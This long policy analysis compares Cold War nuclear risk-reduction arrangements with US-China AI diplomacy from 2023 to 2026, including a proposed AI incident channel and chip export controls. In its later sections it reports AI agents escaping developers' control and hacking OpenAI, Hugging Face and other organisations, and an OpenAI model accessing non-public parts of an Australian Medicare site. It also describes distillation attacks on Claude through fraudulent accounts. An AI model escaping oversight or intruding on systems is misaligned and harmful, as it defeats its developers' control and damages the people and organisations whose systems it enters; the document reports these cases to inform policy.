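The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged warnings and safety advice while each was building weapons to destroy the other, so rivalry alone doesn't rule out such exchanges. The historical record shows what rival governments did over decades, which a model or survey can't. But many of the people who wrote that record had taken part in the exchanges, and most of the best-known cases went well.

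### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev both feared nuclear war, but their messages to each other sometimes took many hours to arrive. According to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020), Washington proposed a direct line that December, Moscow accepted in April 1963, and a teletype link was running by the end of August.

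According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements*, the United States and the Soviet Union had both called for faster communication between their leaders in 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis, but Moscow tied its version to a plan for general disarmament. After the crisis, the United States proposed a hotline as a separate agreement. The hotline was easy to accept because it revealed nothing about either side's forces. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped for larger ones.

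How well the hotline worked depended on how leaders used it. American and Soviet leaders exchanged twenty messages during the 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, and the Federation of American Scientists credits the line with preventing misunderstandings about American fleet movements. Miller is more critical, noting that nobody used the line in the tense weeks before that war and that, at the worst moment, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action. President Johnson responded by moving the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. Later presidents also used the line for warnings. In October 2016, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*, Barack Obama used it to tell Vladimir Putin not to disrupt the American election with hackers.

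In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in each capital staffed around the clock. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, report that the staff test the line with human contact every two hours. Because contact is routine, neither side has to worry that it will look like a sign of panic, as a call on an emergency telephone might. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the centres have proved their worth but admit that their effect is hard to measure. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to develop a similar habit of regular contact around their planned AI incident channel.

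### Locks and accident notices

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries clearly gained from preventing an accidental escalation, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without exposing sensitive details of the weapons. The transfer was one-way, so it falls outside the five levels of cooperation, although it passed on the kind of knowledge that level 3 covers. Its effect is hard to trace because the Soviet Union had no duty to report how it used the designs.

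The two countries' 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents did create duties. Both governments feared that the other might mistake a fault or an unauthorised act for an attack. The text, in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), requires a notice in three situations:

- An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon.
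- A missile warning system detects unidentified objects, or there are signs of interference with it.
- A country plans to launch a missile beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

The first two duties apply only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, and the government that would have to give notice decides whether it could. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, either side may send or request information but doesn't have to. Each side also promised to maintain its own safeguards "as it deems necessary", so the other had nothing to inspect.

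A duty to notify is weak when only the country that owes the notice knows that anything has happened. The false alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed in September 1983 came close to this situation. He made the decision alone, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s.

### Rules for two navies

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped into each other and aircraft made threatening passes over them. Although the danger was visible, negotiations took years to begin. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States offered talks in March 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It required crews to keep a safe distance, use agreed signals and avoid simulated attacks. Each navy would pass complaints to the other through its attaché, and delegations would meet every year.

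The American admiral who led the first review, John Weinel, told his team, "Take no interest whatsoever in any kinds of secrets." *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) adds that when an airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, Weinel falsely told his counterpart that the Americans were still searching through it. The Soviet admiral then praised Weinel's honesty around Washington.

Incidents fell substantially over the next decade, and some of the change followed specific complaints. In 1983 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said the Soviet Navy had stopped certain kinds of harassment after the Americans raised them at an annual meeting. The US Navy had likewise changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers. This evidence is better than any for the hotline because it links the talks to particular changes in behaviour on both sides.

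The agreement also survived periods of high tension. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet forces of breaking the rules six times in eight days around one American ship. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how a Pentagon legal adviser argued that the review existed to deal with such violations. The American delegation went to Moscow for the review but skipped the lavish entertainment. In 1983, after the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner, its navy harassed American and Japanese ships at the recovery site. The harassment stopped after the Americans protested under the agreement.

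Winkler relies heavily on American naval officers, who had reason to be proud of the agreement. According to a book review from the Naval Historical Foundation (2018), Winkler's own history lists more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972 involving the Soviet, Russian or Chinese navies, or about seven a year. The rules also covered only the high seas. In 1988, according to a review from Air University, two American warships sailed close to Crimea to assert a right of passage, and both were rammed.

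### Securing the Soviet arsenal

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, US officials worried less about a nuclear attack than about theft, smuggling and unpaid scientists selling what they knew. Under the Nunn-Lugar programme, the United States helped Russia dismantle weapons, guard nuclear material and find work for weapons scientists. Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015) puts the cost at about $2 billion over two decades.

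Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories also worked together directly. In *Epilogue*, Hecker (2023) argues that joint science came first and built the trust that security work needed, and that neither side gave up national secrets. Nearly 25 years after the Soviet collapse, nobody had stolen a Russian nuclear weapon and very little material had gone missing. Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, helped lead this work and wants it to resume. Nobody can know what would have happened without the cooperation, but it addressed a specific danger with physical improvements such as fences and cameras, so it probably deserves more credit than a communications line that leaders seldom used.

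US-Russian cooperation on nuclear security ended in stages. Russia withdrew its defence ministry from the joint programme in 2013. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, both governments stopped their weapons scientists from meeting, and the US Energy Department slowed projects involving exchange visits, as the Pulitzer Center reported. That December, Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, told American officials that it would accept no more help with guarding its sites. Congress provided none of the $92.3 million the Energy Department had requested for Russia. In 2016, Russia suspended an agreement under which each country would dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium. According to Hecker (2016), Putin's conditions for resuming it included a smaller NATO presence in eastern Europe and compensation for sanctions.

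Neither the United States nor Russia gained a military advantage from poorly guarded plutonium, so general hostility explains the break in their cooperation better than an arms race does. The same may be true of some refusals to share AI safety information. Hecker adds that each government treated what the other wanted as a favour, with Washington withholding scientific work and Moscow withholding security work.

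The nuclear help had also been lopsided. Moscow came to describe the 1990s as a time when Washington exploited Russian weakness, and Rosatom said it would resume cooperation only on terms of "equality, mutual benefit and respect". The naval agreement put the same duties on both sides, which may be one reason it lasted through the Soviet war in Afghanistan, while the nuclear work broke down during the conflict over Ukraine.

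### A ban without inspections

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention required far more than any of these arrangements, because its members gave up a whole class of weapon. It reached level 5 on the scale of cooperation (restraint) without level 4 (verification). CISSM (2019), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, explains that Moscow would not consider inspections on its own territory until the late 1980s.

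President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how the Soviet government chose at about the same time to build a large programme based on new biotechnology. The programme used five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and factories under civilian cover, including a supposed pharmaceutical business. Defectors revealed its full size in 1989 and 1992, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

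In the late 1960s, the United States ran a covert campaign that falsely implied it had a secret biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises the view of Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg that this may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped developing biological weapons. If so, the Soviet Union broke the ban partly because it thought the United States was doing the same, and neither side could prove otherwise.

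### The same naval rules with China

American officials considered proposing a hotline to China in 1971, but the two countries didn't agree on one until 1998. That year, their defence ministries also signed a maritime safety agreement that borrowed many provisions from the U.S.-Soviet agreement. In 2014 they added rules of behaviour, including the old ban on simulated attacks. Dangerous encounters continued, and according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, these arrangements have held up less well than the U.S.-Soviet agreement. Since the rules are so similar, the difference must be mostly due to factors other than their wording.

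One reason is that the two countries disagree about where the rules should apply. China claims a right to control foreign military activity up to 200 miles from its coast, while the United States regards those waters as open to everyone. Publicity also makes compromise harder. In the 1980s a Soviet admiral admitted in a private review that a pilot had broken the rules and promised to punish him. Today each side may first hear of a complaint on social media, where admitting fault would be humiliating.

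The American admiral Samuel Paparo offered a more troubling explanation, that Chinese crews had orders to be aggressive. If so, rules for avoiding accidents can't do much, because the encounters are deliberate. The agreements also bind only the defence ministries, and Beijing has repeatedly told its ministry to break off military contacts, usually over Taiwan. In November 2023, China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to restore them. Because political disputes can interrupt these contacts, they are likely to be unavailable when the two militaries most need them.

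### What helped, and how much

The hotline, the naval rules and the work on Russian nuclear sites each followed a recent scare. The scare before the hotline made governments accept an idea they already had. But the effect of a scare fades over time. Hecker says that the laboratories' cooperation had been declining for a decade before 2014, and Miller notes that crisis communication lost priority as fear of nuclear war receded. The kind of fear also matters. Fear of an accident gave the superpowers a shared problem to work on, but fear of a secret American weapons programme may have encouraged Moscow to expand its own.

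Most of the arrangements that lasted, such as the hotline and the naval rules, revealed little about either side's military strength. By contrast, checking the biological weapons ban required letting foreigners into laboratories. The work on Russian nuclear sites is a partial exception, but Russia accepted it when it was short of money and ended it after rebuilding its military.

Regular meetings, and an organisation on each side that wants them, seem to matter more than keeping the same officials in post. Weinel and his Soviet counterpart met two years running, but the naval reviews continued after Weinel had left. Some weapons scientists worked together for much longer, yet their trust in each other couldn't keep the work going once their governments forbade them to meet. One American delegate thought the Soviet Navy valued the agreement because dealing directly with the US Navy set it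 apart from the other Soviet services.

These cases are well known, which probably makes cooperation look easier than it was. In 1958, experts from both sides met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent surprise attacks, but the talks produced no results. The economist Thomas Schelling, an early advocate of the hotline, complained in 1984 that few further steps had followed it. A fair test would also count the scares after which rivals did nothing, but these leave fewer documents and are not commemorated.

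### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Bucknall and colleagues accept the Cold War precedents as evidence that rivals can cooperate on dangerous technology. The comparison is limited because some AI safety methods also make a model more capable, while a lock on a warhead does not increase its explosive power.

Some critics doubt that the precedents apply even to Chinese ships. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* calls the 1972 agreement a Cold War instrument and argues that treating China in those terms would harm both countries. It also objects that China often confronts other ships with law enforcement vessels, fishing boats and small cargo ships, which a deal between navies wouldn't cover.

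That second objection is stronger for AI. In 1971 each government made promises about weapons it controlled. But private companies build most frontier AI, so a government can pass on a warning only if the company tells it what happened. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore need domestic rules requiring companies to report incidents, which the nuclear agreements did not need.

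An AI incident is also harder to define than a missile launch. Sensors can detect a launch, and the country responsible knows that the missile is its own. An AI agent that escapes from a test could go unnoticed for weeks, or be mistaken for an ordinary hacker. The 1971 phrase "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" could apply to AI, but governments would have to replace the possible detonation with some other threshold, which might be an agent running outside its developer's control on computers in the other country. Until they agree on a threshold, they could copy the looser clause that allows either side to inform the other or ask questions. They would not need to define an incident to use that clause, but it would leave each government free to stay silent.

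For agreements on restraint, AI resembles biological weapons more than missiles. The Soviet Union was able to hide its biological weapons programme in civilian institutes because much of the equipment and knowledge had legitimate uses, as they do in AI. Training a frontier model takes a large number of advanced chips, which inspectors could count. But running a trained model takes far fewer, so counting chips would do less to verify a country's promise about how it uses its models.

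## The record of US-China talks on AI from 2023 to 2026

The public record of US-China talks on AI since 2023 consists mostly of short statements, and each government usually writes its own. Nothing they have published on AI is as specific as the 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, which set out when the two countries had to warn each other. Comparing the American and Chinese statements is the best way to find out what the governments agreed. Both have publicly accepted any commitment that appears in both versions, but a commitment that only one reports could be a private understanding, an exaggeration or a misunderstanding, and outsiders can rarely tell which.

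The table places each step on the five levels of cooperation.

| Date | Step | In both governments' accounts | Only in Washington's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Level 1: a shared statement of concern | |
| May 2024 | Geneva talks | Level 1: an exchange of views | |
| November 2024 | Statement on nuclear weapons | Level 5 in content, with no checks: humans decide on nuclear use | |
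| May 2026 | Beijing summit | Level 1: a promise to hold talks | The aim of keeping AI models from non-state groups |
| 20 September 2026 | New York talks | Level 1: talks on AI | Level 2: an American proposal for an alert system |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Washington summit | Level 1: the AI Dialogue. Level 2: a promise to set up the incident channel | An agreement to call AI "super intelligence" |
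| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen meeting | Level 1: more talk of cooperation on AI | Level 5 in content, with no checks: humans take part in major military decisions |

### From Bletchley to the statement on nuclear weapons

In November 2023, Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States, China and more than two dozen other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic harm. The signatories also agreed that many of the risks were international and required countries to cooperate. The declaration was easy for the United States and China to sign because it did not require either country to report anything or stop doing anything.

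Two weeks later, President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), China's delegation included its internet regulator, its industry ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, and the two sides compared their approaches to AI safety.

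Both governments sounded satisfied with the talks in the statements compared in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Washington called the talks "candid and constructive" and part of "responsibly managing competition". Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and stressed carrying out what the two presidents had agreed. At the meeting, however, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese objected to US export controls and wanted the United Nations to have a leading role in governing AI, according to a commentary in Project Syndicate.

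Competition was therefore on the agenda of a meeting about safety, although it didn't prevent the meeting. China-US Focus (2024) reported that the meeting produced no decisions, deliverables or joint statement. Some explanations have little to do with rivalry. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the make-up of the delegations, and want future ones to pair senior officials with technical experts. The Project Syndicate commentary argues that the two governments meant different things by "AI governance", because American rules mostly deal with specific harms, one sector at a time.

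The United States and China agreed to a second round of AI talks when Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met Chinese officials, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. The second round did not take place before Biden left office.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi also affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The statement is a promise of restraint, which is level 5. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, it has no means of verification, and neither side can inspect the other's command systems. It also probably required neither side to change its policy. The United States had already adopted the same rule in 2022, and China had shown no public sign of wanting a machine to make the decision.

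### The lull and the return to talks

After Geneva, the two governments held no formal talks on AI for about two years, according to *China US launch AI dialogue*. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a review from Sandia National Laboratories, called the results up to then "modest". Competition over AI may have contributed to the lull, but the United States also changed presidents during it, and Donald Trump then escalated a trade war with China. Either event could have interrupted talks on almost any subject.

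Interest in talks revived in spring 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks, and Chow reports that high-level concern about AI then rose in both countries. According to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*, White House officials acknowledged that such systems made a "channel of communication" with China essential. China had meanwhile suggested formal talks led by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice finance minister Liao Min.

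Expectations were low partly because neither man's ministry specialises in AI. According to a commentary from Fudan University, the choice was practical because the trade teams already met often and had a stable way of working, and these teams would probably steer the talks towards trade issues such as export controls. This arrangement gives the AI talks regular access to senior officials, but it also means that the next trade dispute could disrupt the talks.

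Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May that their governments would hold talks on AI. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that Bessent described a narrow security aim, a protocol on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". A few days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun described a joint role for the two countries as leading powers, saying they should promote AI's development and improve its governance for the good of humanity, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo did not mention non-state groups or any other danger.

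Little followed for two months. In June the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, said the world did not want an "AI Iron Curtain" and that competition and cooperation over AI should coexist (South China Morning Post, *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*). In July, news emerged that the two governments planned to discuss AI around Xi's visit to Washington in September. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American interest in talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand, having just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. An offer to talk about safety can thus look like an attempt to gain a competitive advantage, which gives the other side a reason to be wary.

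### New York and Washington in September

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, a few days before the summit. According to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Bessent told reporters that the two countries had established an AI dialogue and might hold its next meeting in two months. He added that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work.

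China's account was much shorter. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is mostly about trade. Its only sentence on AI says the two sides "also held dialogues on AI-related issues", with no mention of an alert system. Beijing may not have decided yet, or may have wanted to leave the announcement to Xi.

Chinese experts were already familiar with the idea of an incident line. In May, a Tsinghua University scholar quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue* had called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and suggested narrow steps, including ways to communicate about AI incidents and joint or parallel exercises. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok that the American proposal could become the first US-China mechanism specifically for an AI crisis. Sun saw it as an advantage that the two governments would only have to accept that they share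 some vulnerabilities, without needing to trust each other first.

At the end of Xi's state visit, the two governments announced the AI Dialogue and the incident channel in almost identical words. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text, and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) gives the White House text. Both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The match suggests that officials negotiated the wording, so the agreement is firmer evidence than anything from New York.

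The American and Chinese texts differ in two ways. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by" November 2026, and the Chinese government wrote "in" November. The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The choice of term would matter if the two governments disagreed about which systems the channel covers. An American official might take "SI incidents" to mean only those involving the most powerful models, while a Chinese official might include incidents involving any AI.

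The Chinese text also announced that the two militaries would conclude, "as soon as possible", a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. The text did not link the memorandum to AI, but officers would probably use such arrangements if an AI error in a military system caused alarm.

In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press described China's one-page statement as light on detail and the summit as lacking major breakthroughs. It also quoted Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make the relationship less dependent on the two leaders. For AI, that would require officials to meet regularly, as the American and Soviet navies did.

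### Mixed messages from the Trump administration

About a week after the deal, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down appeals for joint work with China. He had just announced the voluntary Accord with American AI companies. He had approved a dialogue and an incident channel with China only days earlier, so he may have been rejecting something more ambitious, such as a joint slowdown. Before the summit, he had refused to slow frontier development and written online, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*.

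Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the most direct evidence of competitive pressure in the diplomatic record, because the decision-maker himself gave it as his motive. However, he was talking about guardrails in general, and limiting American companies is different from sharing a warning or a test method with China. His stated reason may also not be his real one.

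Some of the administration's resistance has little to do with China. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said after the summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control". Stan reports that the United States also asked the G20, a group of major economies that includes many of its allies, not to govern AI. Trump repeated his opposition to global rules in November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. An objection to any international authority over AI would apply to rules written with Britain or Japan as much as with China, so it fits a domestic political explanation better than one based on the AI race.

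Bessent has been more willing to describe possible cooperation. He said in a speech in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". That would be level 3 cooperation, the first in this record. He also wanted to discuss keeping human judgement in command of the technology. But this was one government's expectation. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary of the planned dialogue did not list either topic.

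### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a limit for military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He counted the agreement among the trip's main achievements.

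China's account does not confirm it. According to Xinhua's full Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account presents human control as a general principle and does not mention military decisions.

The two leaders may have reached an understanding that Beijing prefers not to publish, or Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi into something more specific. China was willing to publish a sentence about human control of nuclear weapons in Lima in 2024, which makes the second possibility harder to dismiss. A promise covering all major military action would go much further, and if China had made one, it would have had an obvious place to announce it.

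Even if the agreement exists, its meaning is unclear. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then referred only to "major" actions. A drone that picks its own target during a battle might violate the first version but not the second. A human could also be "involved" by approving a list of targets in a few seconds, without time to question it. Neither government has proposed a way to check compliance.

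Bessent insisted that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", but added that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He evidently thinks the two countries can compete over AI capability and still agree on how to use it. Cold War history partly supports him, because the superpowers made similar bargains, though the more durable ones specified exactly what each side had to do.

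In Xinhua's account, Trump also called for closer cooperation on "super intelligence". He may have been thinking of commerce, because in that sentence AI follows farm products and energy, both of which the United States wants to sell to China. The remark therefore may not be a reversal of what he said at the start of October. The Chinese text uses his term only there, and uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence when reporting Xi's words.

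The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for what both governments call a constructive relationship of strategic stability, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The plan could give the AI talks a timetable, but neither side has published one.

### The November exchange and the Miami summit

The September agreement set only one deadline, for an AI exchange in November, and it is not clear whether that exchange took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the Dialogue. On 17 November, the day before the APEC summit opened, the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange, according to EconoTimes. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions neither the Dialogue nor the incident channel. The two governments might count the leaders' conversation as the exchange, or officials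 might have met without publicity.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade is their main unfinished business. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that they have yet to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and that their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. They could announce at the meeting who will run the incident channel, which wouldn't require the G20 to adopt any rules. A wider agreement on AI there looks unlikely, because the United States is the host and opposes a role for the G20 in governing AI.

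### Why the talks may have resumed

The order of events fits the view that shared danger leads rivals to cooperate. The Beijing summit followed the announcement of Mythos, and the September deal followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control. In July, a swarm of OpenAI models broke out of its training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then found that its own models had compromised three other organisations. The German Marshall Fund reported further cases involving Google's Gemini and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Officials in both countries therefore had examples from domestic companies to worry about.

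But in the same months, the two governments were also calming a trade war, and their leaders had planned four meetings in one year and needed something to announce at each. China's list of eight results from Washington includes tariff cuts, drug enforcement and the arrival of two giant pandas at Atlanta's zoo. An AI channel with no details is easy to add to a list like that. The order of events can't show whether fear of AI or the summit produced the deal.

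Competition was not easing at the time. On 8 September, less than three weeks before the deal, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, a charge that Beijing called groundless. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. This record is hard to reconcile with the claim that competition always stops rivals from talking or from promising to notify each other.

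The record is consistent with a weaker version of the claim, that competition lets governments reach levels 1 and 2 but keeps them from going higher. Neither government has confirmed an exchange of test methods or any kind of verification. But the record would look the same if the talks were still too new to have gone further, or if they were run by trade officials with little technical knowledge. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the proposed alert system would do little to reduce competition, because companies on both sides would keep pressing for an advantage.

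### What the incident channel still lacks

Neither government has said who will staff the channel, which determines how fast a warning travels and whether the person who receives it understands it. The US Treasury under Bessent negotiated the channel, but its officials are not experts on escaped AI agents, and an alert could arrive at any hour. Sun recommends naming contact points in advance. Earlier lines between Washington and Beijing have not always worked. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade.

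There is also no public threshold for reporting. The American proposal in September covered incidents that could threaten national security, but in November Bessent spoke of "serious incidents", which could be a lower bar. The White House fact sheet on the deal gives no definition. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also leaves unclear what information a notice would have to contain. A high threshold would keep the channel free for emergencies but leave many warnings unsent. A low threshold would require each government to reveal more of its companies' failures, and officials may start to ignore routine notices.

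The third gap is how a government should respond to a warning. It could help contain the damage, ask questions or retaliate, and the two sides have not said publicly which they expect. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A promise to answer within a few hours and hold off public accusations for a day or two would help without revealing secrets.

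Some of these details may exist in private, and ten weeks is a short time to build such a system. The Cold War hotline took more than four months to start working. But the incident channel also depends on companies, and Harjani notes that the plan leaves out the private sector.

### The Medicare incident as a test

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's models accessed non-public parts of an Australian government website that provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise and that it had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. The Australian government did not learn of the incident until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects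 minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

The incident channel did not exist in June, and it would not have helped Australia anyway because it links only Washington and Beijing. But suppose the same model had entered a similar Chinese government website after the channel opened.

OpenAI would first have to notice what its model had done. If it took weeks to find the intrusion in its records, a communication line between the governments could not make up for the lost time. OpenAI would then have to tell the US government, where an official would have to decide whether to tell China. Under the threshold that Bessent described in September, that official could reasonably stay silent, because a breach of health statistics that involved no patient records doesn't look like a threat to national security. The phrase "serious incidents" might or might not cover it. A threshold based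 on whose computers the agent had entered would settle the question.

Chinese security staff might find the intrusion before any notice arrived and suspect espionage. If Washington then explained that it was only a test that went wrong, the explanation would sound like an excuse. It would be much easier to believe if Washington sent it within a day of the discovery, listed the addresses the agent had used and confirmed that OpenAI had shut the agent down, since the Chinese could check the message against their own records.

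If Beijing published the warning as proof of American recklessness, Washington would be less likely to send another. Beijing would have the same reason to hold back if Washington publicized its warning about a Chinese agent that had got into an American system. The escape of Kimi K3 from its test environment suggests that such an intrusion could happen.

Australia is a close American ally and is not racing the United States to build frontier AI, so rivalry between the two countries can't explain why it waited about three months for the news. Slow detection, commercial embarrassment or the lack of a clear duty to report might explain the delay, and each could also delay a warning to China, even if Washington and Beijing were on good terms. This is only one case, and competition between AI companies may have made OpenAI less willing to come forward.

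## Chip controls, copying disputes and exchanges between laboratories

Most safety information is shared outside diplomatic channels. Companies publish test results, scientists meet at conferences, and government institutes test models from other countries. Competition could reduce these exchanges even while presidents promise to talk. The two disputes most likely to do so are over Chinese access to American chips and the copying of American models.

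### How the chip controls work

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export its most advanced AI chips to China. Sellers apply to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which used to refuse applications by default. On 15 January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications for some chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

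The controls also depend on who the buyer is. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that since 17 November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips go. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the requirement covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

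A Chinese developer could still rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre and train a model on them without buying or importing any. The rule that BIS issued on 16 November 2026 closes much of this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it handles in each operation. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, would reach it. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

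The rule could slow Chinese developers. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

The November rule covers chips and related software and technology, not safety findings. It also removed a Biden-era export category for AI model weights. If the chip controls reduce the flow of safety information, they must do so indirectly, for example by creating distrust or making people wary of contact with the other side.

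### Why copying disputes make laboratories more secretive

Disputes over distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, affect safety information more directly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which can teach another model how to work through a problem. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

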